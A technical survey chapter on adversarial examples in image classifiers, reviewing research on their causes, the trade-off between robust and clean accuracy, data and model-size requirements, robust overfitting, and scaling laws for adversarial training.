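Stronger correlations in the data made the networks arrange their classes more similarly. Two arrangements that differ only by a rotation have the same overlaps, so the same attack is best against both. But a network with one dimension per class was not vulnerable in this task, so the data alone did not cause the weakness. The transfer of attacks between networks therefore rules out purely accidental pockets as the main cause, but it does not show that the weakness lies in the data.

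### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

Researchers call the set of natural images the data manifold, which is different from a network's perceptual manifold. Nobody knows the exact data manifold for photographs, so *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) introduced FONTS, a dataset whose manifold is known because every possible image comes from a known formula. FONTS contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts.

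They attacked small convolutional networks using PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image that the formula could produce with the same letter and typeface. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, where they approximated the manifold using each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

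The right angle is less informative than it seems. For a given letter and typeface, the formula has only six adjustable numbers, while an image has 784 pixels. A random perturbation would therefore also move an image away from the manifold by about 99.6% of the perturbation's length. The result shows that PGD doesn't mainly follow the ways real letters vary, but any account that places adversarial examples off the manifold predicts this.

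Stutz and colleagues next searched for adversarial examples on the manifold. Instead of changing pixels, the attacker changed the numbers that generate the image:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ turns a list of numbers into an image, $z$ is the list that produces the original image, $f$ is the classifier, and $\eta$ limits the size of the change $\zeta$. For real datasets, they trained a separate generative model for each class to stand in for $\mathrm{dec}$, so that the altered image should still belong to its original class.

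On-manifold adversarial examples existed but were much harder to find. They usually changed the pixels more than ordinary adversarial examples did, and in ways a person could describe, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

To see how each kind of attack relates to ordinary mistakes, Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the number of images grew and the test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. A perturbation budget of 0.3 may be large enough to fool almost any undefended network, which would hide an improvement. But on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, measuring the average size of the perturbation led to the same conclusion.

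On-manifold adversarial examples are thus rare test errors that an attacker finds by searching, like the errors in Gilmer and colleagues' sphere task. Concentration of measure may explain why those errors are so close to other images. It explains ordinary attacks less well, because these attacks leave the data manifold and do not become harder as the network makes fewer mistakes on the manifold.

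### Changing one suspected cause at a time

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tested six proposed causes by varying each and attacking the resulting networks with FGSM. They chose this weak attack because a strong one might have defeated every network and hidden the differences between them. Because the attack was weak, gradient masking could explain some of the apparent gains in robustness.

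One test of linearity used MNIST networks trained with different amounts of weight decay. Stronger decay lowered the networks' confidence in adversarial examples, but no setting was consistently more accurate under attack. The test is imperfect because weight decay shrinks the weights, which makes the slope gentler but doesn't necessarily make the network less linear.

They also removed the requirement that the class probabilities add up to one. This lowered confidence, but it improved accuracy only for budgets below about 0.1 and reduced accuracy for larger ones. In another test, they removed the CIFAR-10 training images that ten shallow networks all got wrong. A deeper network trained on the rest was more accurate under attack than one trained after removing the same number of images at random.

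The last test varied the arrangement of the classes. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of three datasets with the same image size, 11 classes, and 1,000 training images per class:

- In the style dataset, each class was a photo-editing style applied to the same photographs. Two pictures in the same style could differ more than two versions of the same picture.
- The content dataset used 11 ordinary ImageNet categories.
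- In the band dataset, each image was random noise within one of 11 brightness ranges.

The network trained on brightness bands was the most robust, and the one trained on styles was the least. Robustness also fell when the bands overlapped more. The bands are about 23 brightness levels wide, so the average image in a band is about 12 levels from the boundary with the next band. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 levels cannot move the image's average brightness that far.

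All three networks took inputs of the same size, so input dimension alone cannot explain the difference. The style result needs more caution, because a small change to a photograph's colours may actually turn one editing style into another.

### Changing only the image size

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, kept the images and classes the same and varied the resolution from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels. They trained 192 networks across three datasets and four architectures, using either ordinary training or one of three defences. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

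The table gives some of their results for photographs of vegetable seeds, with perturbation sizes converted to the root-mean-square change per value and the L2 norm of the whole perturbation. The ResNet-50 is adversarially trained. The other network is an ordinarily trained classifier that uses CLIP's image encoder.

| Image size | ResNet-50, change per value | ResNet-50, L2 norm | CLIP, change per value | CLIP, L2 norm |
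|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128×128 | 2.55/255 | 2.2 | 0.24/255 | 0.21 |
| 256×256 | 2.19/255 | 3.8 | 0.15/255 | 0.27 |
| 400×400 | 1.68/255 | 4.6 | 0.11/255 | 0.29 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that larger images are easier to attack, which is true of the necessary change per value but not of the L2 norm, which rises with image size. Between 128×128 and 400×400, the number of values grows almost tenfold. The change per value would have fallen by a factor of 3.1 if the necessary L2 norm had stayed constant, as in the simplest concentration results, and not at all if the extra pixels had only repeated information. It fell by a factor of 1.5 for ResNet-50 and 2.3 for CLIP.

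The CLIP encoder resizes every image to 224×224, so a larger network input cannot explain CLIP's trend. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also estimated that the images of a class fill a smaller share of the input space as resolution rises, so the assumptions behind the inevitability theorems fail even though the change per value shrinks. They do not determine whether the trend comes from how geometry and data interact or from the networks' architecture.

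### Compatible accounts and the missing intervention

Several explanations can be true together because they describe different steps. If a network gives large weights to non-robust features, its output changes steeply in directions where images barely vary. Tanay and Griffin describe a tilted boundary in the same way. Superposition and curvature can both make such a network easier to fool.

The evidence gives less support to claims that any one of these is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. Non-robust features cannot be the only cause, because a new network trained on Nakkiran's adversarial examples learns nothing about real images. Linearity alone does not determine which networks are vulnerable, and concentration of measure allows classifiers much more robust than any trained so far.

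Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. They list six phenomena it could explain, including transfer, the noise-like look of perturbations and the success of training on seemingly mislabelled images. Other accounts also explain several of these, so the list is weak evidence for superposition in particular.

Li, Fan and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a cause of adversarial vulnerability should show both that reducing it makes a network more robust and that increasing it makes the network less robust. Ilyas and colleagues have shown that reducing non-robust features makes full-sized image classifiers more robust, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues have shown the same for curvature.

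Nobody has done the equivalent for superposition throughout a real network. The experiment would vary the overlap between features while keeping the data, architecture and clean accuracy fixed, then measure robust accuracy under strong attacks.

The narrow layer in Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers comes closest, but it directly controls the overlap only in the last layer. Narrowing the layer also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 89.3% with ten dimensions to 58.7% with two. The drop was smaller in a ResNet-50, so that would be a better starting point for such an experiment.

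## Why robust accuracy stays below ordinary accuracy

A network's robust accuracy can never exceed its clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues labels 93.7% of clean test images correctly but only 73.7% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, by about eight percentage points in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. Researchers have attributed the gap between clean and robust accuracy to a conflict between the two goals, a shortage of training images, networks that are too small, and the benchmark.

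### A task with a provable trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robust and ordinary accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. Their artificial task has many weak features and one strong feature that matches the label with probability $p$. Tramèr and Boneh used a task of the same form to compare L1 and L∞ attacks.

In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, the sign of their sum gave the correct label 99.9% of the time, and an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.06 reduced this to 0.1%. If $p$ is 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

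No classifier can have both advantages. Consider inputs whose weak features point to +1 but whose strong feature points to −1. On clean data, 5% of the +1 inputs look like this, and under attack 95% of the −1 inputs do. A classifier that answers −1 for a fifth of such inputs gets 1% of the clean +1 inputs wrong and 19% of the attacked −1 inputs right. Each percentage point of clean accuracy that the developer gives up therefore buys at most 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, if clean accuracy is $1-\delta$,

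$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. More data cannot raise these limits, because they apply even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distributions.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real datasets. When they used few images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, because the attacked copies served as extra training data. As the number of images grew, the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than ordinary ones. They attribute the loss to adversarial training discarding non-robust features.

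One objection to the idea of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is that people are both robust and accurate. "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" argues in reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that people ignore.

### Whether the image classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, deny that the trade-off is inherent in image classification. They measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. An attack with a budget of 0.031 can bring two images at most 0.062 closer together, even if it changes both, so it cannot make images of different classes identical.

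Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust whenever the classes are at least twice the attack budget apart. Their classifier picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. If the attack budget is 0.031 and the classes are at least 0.212 apart, an attacked image of a cat is within 0.031 of the original and at least 0.181 from any member of another class, so the classifier still labels it a cat. The classes in MNIST and two other datasets are also at least twice the attack budget apart, after the removal of a few duplicates and noisy images from the other two.

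The measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the L∞ distance between two images is their largest difference in any single value, and two photographs almost always differ a lot in at least one of 3,072 values. A sample from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the test, even though the trade-off provably exists in that task. Among 50,000 such inputs, the closest two with different labels would typically be about 4.4 apart, over 30 times the required 0.12.

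Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the available images, not the full distribution. They argue that any closer pairs of photographs from different classes must be too rare to appear in the test sets. But close pairs would never appear in a sample from the artificial task either. Their theorem shows that some classifier would make no errors on these test images, but not that anyone could learn it from the training images.

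Their experiments give a better reason to doubt that the trade-off is the main problem. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network was both accurate and robust on its training images, but much less so on test images. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 93.5% on training images to 43.5% on test images, and its clean accuracy fell from 99.8% to 83.5%.

Yang and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With TRADES, dropout raised accuracy under PGD from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve accuracy under attack.

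### How many examples robustness requires

Ludwig Schmidt, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had noticed the same gap between training and test images two years earlier. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), they prove that a shortage of examples alone can cause it. In their artificial task, the inputs of each of two classes follow a normal distribution around a class average, and one average is the negative of the other. The developer has to estimate these averages from examples.

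Suppose each input has 3,072 values, each value of a class average is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5. With a single example, the developer can use it as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out when the classifier adds up thousands of terms, so clean accuracy is about 99.6%.

Under attack, the noise in the weights does not cancel. The attacker can lower the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes the weights about 3.7 times as large on average as those of the true class average. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, accuracy falls to about 1%. Averaging ten examples instead removes most of this noise and raises robust accuracy to about 98%.

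Schmidt and colleagues prove that with $d$ input values, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy on this task grows roughly as

$$n \approx \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d},$$

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, whereas one example is enough for clean accuracy at any $d$. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm and every type of classifier. At the same budget, moving from 3,072 values to the 150,528 of a typical ImageNet input would multiply the required number by seven.

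The distribution of the data also matters. In a second artificial task, every value is +1 or −1, much like MNIST's pixels, which are nearly black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding removes the perturbation. On MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues found that adding such a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had learned to threshold its inputs without being given such a layer.

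Neither task gives a number for CIFAR-10, whose photographs are not noisy copies of a class average. But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for provably robust networks. It concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise well, so the amount of training data is very important.

### Robust overfitting

If a network has too few examples, training for longer may make it worse on new ones. This rarely happens in ordinary deep learning, and developers often train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that it happens regularly in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training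 images kept falling. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, test accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

The finding changed how researchers judged earlier progress. TRADES had a reported accuracy of 56.6% under the same attack on CIFAR-10, which looked like a clear improvement over plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy was 49.4%. Most of its advantage had come from stopping early, and PGD training did equally well when they stopped it at its best point. They chose that point by test accuracy, which makes the result slightly too optimistic, but the reported TRADES result benefited in the same way.

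Weight penalties, several ways of altering the training images, and changing the network's size worked no better than early stopping alone. Adding unlabelled images sometimes worked better, but the results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

### Synthetic images

The most successful remedy has been to generate more training images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model than earlier work but almost the same training procedure. The table compares results for the WideResNet-70-16 network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One pass means 50,000 images, counting both real and synthetic ones.

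| Synthetic images | Generator | Passes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 200 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million | Older | 800 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million | Older | 2,000 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 1 million | Newer | 400 | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| 5 million | Newer | 800 | 92.6% | 67.9% |
| 50 million | Newer | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

In the last three rows, the networks with more images also trained for longer, so those rows mix the two effects. The comparison between generators is cleaner. After 2,000 passes, the newer generator gave 4.6 points more robust accuracy than the older one with half as many images. Wang and colleagues report that enough of these images also eliminated robust overfitting.

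From the first row to the last, clean accuracy rose by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.6. A strict trade-off would have pushed them in opposite directions. The joint rise shows that earlier networks were well short of any limit of the kind Tsipras and colleagues describe on CIFAR-10. It is still consistent with their result, because the limit only matters once a network is close to it.

The newer generator learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so its synthetic images drew on no outside photographs. The original images apparently contain more information useful for robustness than adversarial training extracts from them directly.

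### The law of robustness

The network may also be too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study how many adjustable weights a smooth function needs to fit its training data. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which the output can change per unit of change in the input. With $n$ training examples, $d$ dimensions and $p$ weights, any function that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

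$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Fitting $n$ examples takes about $n$ weights, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant of about 1 takes $nd$ weights, where $d$ is the input dimension. Halving the Lipschitz constant requires four times as many weights.

The proof depends on concentration of measure. The output of a smooth function on high-dimensional data is nearly the same for almost every input, so a given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is unlikely to match random labels of +1 and −1:

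1. The chance of matching all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
2. If the developer can choose among $N$ functions, the chance that any of them matches is at most $N$ times as large.
3. A network with $p$ weights offers roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. One of them can match the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at three million. They estimate that MNIST images have 15 to 150 effective dimensions, so the law requires one to ten million weights. For ImageNet, they estimate that it requires 10 to 100 billion weights, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to one billion.

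They call these estimates highly speculative. The law concerns L2 changes and training error, while the experiments measured L∞ attacks and test accuracy, and nobody knows the effective dimension or the noise level of real images. The estimates also ignore the constants in the proof. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) derives the same law with explicit constants, including a factor of $1/2^9$ in front of the square root. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, $nd$ is 154 million, but the proven minimum for a Lipschitz constant of 1 is under 600 weights when the other constants are 1, so the law describes only how the required size grows.

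Later theorists have relaxed the assumptions of the law of robustness. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends it to data without the concentration property, and *Four Extensions* covers functions with several outputs, such as classifiers.

The law explains little of the gap on CIFAR-10 test images. The network that Yang and colleagues trained resisted PGD on 93.5% of its training images, so it was large enough to fit them robustly. The law also does not apply when training stops before the network fits the noise, which Bubeck and Sellke note is consistent with the success of early stopping.

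### A formula for robust loss

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of network size, amount of data and image quality together. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero when they match. The best generator had an FID of 1.65 and the worst 35.5.

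They then fitted a formula for the test loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images as TRADES does. For $N$ weights, $D$ training images and an FID of $F$, the fitted formula is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a floor that neither a larger network nor a larger dataset can lower. Lower-quality images raise this floor and reduce the share of the loss that more images can remove.

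Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss $L$ into accuracy under PGD with a straight line fitted to their results, $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. The table applies both formulas to their best network, which has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million samples, and to two networks with unlimited size and data.

| Case | Size term | Data term | Floor | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network, FID 1.65 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 74% |
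| Unlimited size and data, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 84% |
| Unlimited size and data, FID 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 90% |

The first prediction is close to the 73.7% measured under AutoAttack. The 90% plateau assumes synthetic images that match real ones perfectly. With the best generator available, the plateau would be about 84%.

Progress towards either limit is slow. Halving the size term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images. Training computation is proportional to both the number of weights and the number of images, so halving both terms takes over 360 times as much.

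Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ floating-point operations. That is some 700 million times the computation used for their best network, and would take 25,000 of the graphics processors then used for AI about 3,000 years. According to the formula, the most efficient way to use that computation would be to train a network with a few trillion weights on tens of trillions of perfect synthetic images. They conclude that the field needs more efficient training methods and better architectures, not only larger runs.

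The formula implied that the earlier record network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the computation used to train it and had been trained on too few images. With the same computation, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost a percentage point more than Wang's network with 267 million.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest run used to fit the formula's main constants took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The best network took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$, so the formula has held at around six times the computation used to fit it. The human-level estimate assumes 700 million times more computation than the best network used. The researchers left two of the generators out of the fit, and the formula predicted the results for both well, but none of the data they trained on had an FID as low as 0.

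Small changes in the method shift the estimated plateau. An alternative formula, which lets networks overfit sooner on poor images, gives a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48 for perfect images. On the same straight line relating loss to robust accuracy, the plateau is then 87% instead of 90%. The line is an extrapolation at this point, since no network in the study came near a loss of 0.48.

Every run used to estimate the floor also followed one recipe, with a WideResNet, the TRADES loss with $\beta = 5$, a ten-step inner attack and CIFAR-10. A different loss function or architecture might have a different floor. Scaling laws for language models have similar limits, but their floor has a natural interpretation as the unpredictability of text. Prescott and colleagues' estimate from the geometry of the images allows a robust accuracy of 93.7%, so it doesn't support treating 90% as a limit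 for every classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues call for tests on other datasets and on vision transformers.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

They looked for independent evidence of a limit by testing whether people can still recognise the attacked images. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a vision-language model from OpenAI, labelled the attacked versions and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people later labelled the clean versions too.

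On average, people correctly labelled about 64% of the images on which the attack had succeeded, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. If people would also have recognised all 7,371 images on which the attack had failed, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%. In one example, the attack had made a horse look like a dog.

The match with the predicted 90% is closer than either estimate justifies. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so they also got at least a tenth of the clean versions wrong. CIFAR-10 images are tiny and some are hard to recognise even without an attack, so the attack did not cause all the human errors. Nobody checked whether people would label the other 7,371 images correctly. Three colleagues who know the dataset are also a small and unusual sample.

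Bartoldson and colleagues used a stricter test to decide which images the attack had made invalid. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object.

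If the benchmark counts these invalid images as errors, robust accuracy understates how often a network agrees with people. Excluding them raises the best network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. But 1,902 of the network's 2,629 errors are on valid images, so invalid images account for just over a quarter of its errors.

The corrected score also favours this network. All 727 images come from its own errors, so removing them can only raise its score. An attack on another network would produce different images, and different ones might be invalid. Less robust networks fail after much smaller changes, which rarely alter what a person sees. Guy Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that adversarial examples fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. A single list of invalid images therefore can't correct every network's score fairly.

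Invalid images also do not make a perfect score impossible. The distance-based classifier that Yang and colleagues describe would keep the label "horse" for the picture that now looks like a dog, because the picture is within 8/255 of a real horse photograph and far from every dog photograph in the dataset. That label would count as correct. Once robust accuracy at this budget passes some point in the low nineties, further gains may mean less agreement with human judgement.

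The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker ten-step attack used in training turned the same horse image into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would still teach the network to call it a horse. If such examples are common, they could explain part of the loss of clean accuracy, but these results are preliminary.

### Scale and robustness in work from 2025 and 2026

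More recent studies on different tasks also suggest that larger models are more robust, with diminishing returns. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared image models from ResNet-50 to much larger ones. The average success rate of the attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. Those attacks used random noise, masks and image corruptions, not gradient-based perturbations of limited size, so the result does not test the formula for CIFAR-10.

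*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation adversarial training takes for language models that classify text. The researchers trained models of different sizes until a gradient-guided attack succeeded at most 10% of the time and clean accuracy was within two points of its starting value. For a spam-detection task, the computation needed grew more slowly than model size, with an exponent between 0.55 and 0.66 when they left out one size at a time. When they trained against a weaker attack that changes tokens at random, no model of any size reached the target.

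Developers can also use more computation when the model is in use. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that doing so made models much more robust to strong attacks on images and text, provided that training had already prepared them to apply security instructions to attacked inputs. Better performance on ordinary data did not by itself improve performance under attack. The paper still lists worse performance on ordinary data as a possible drawback of adversarial training.
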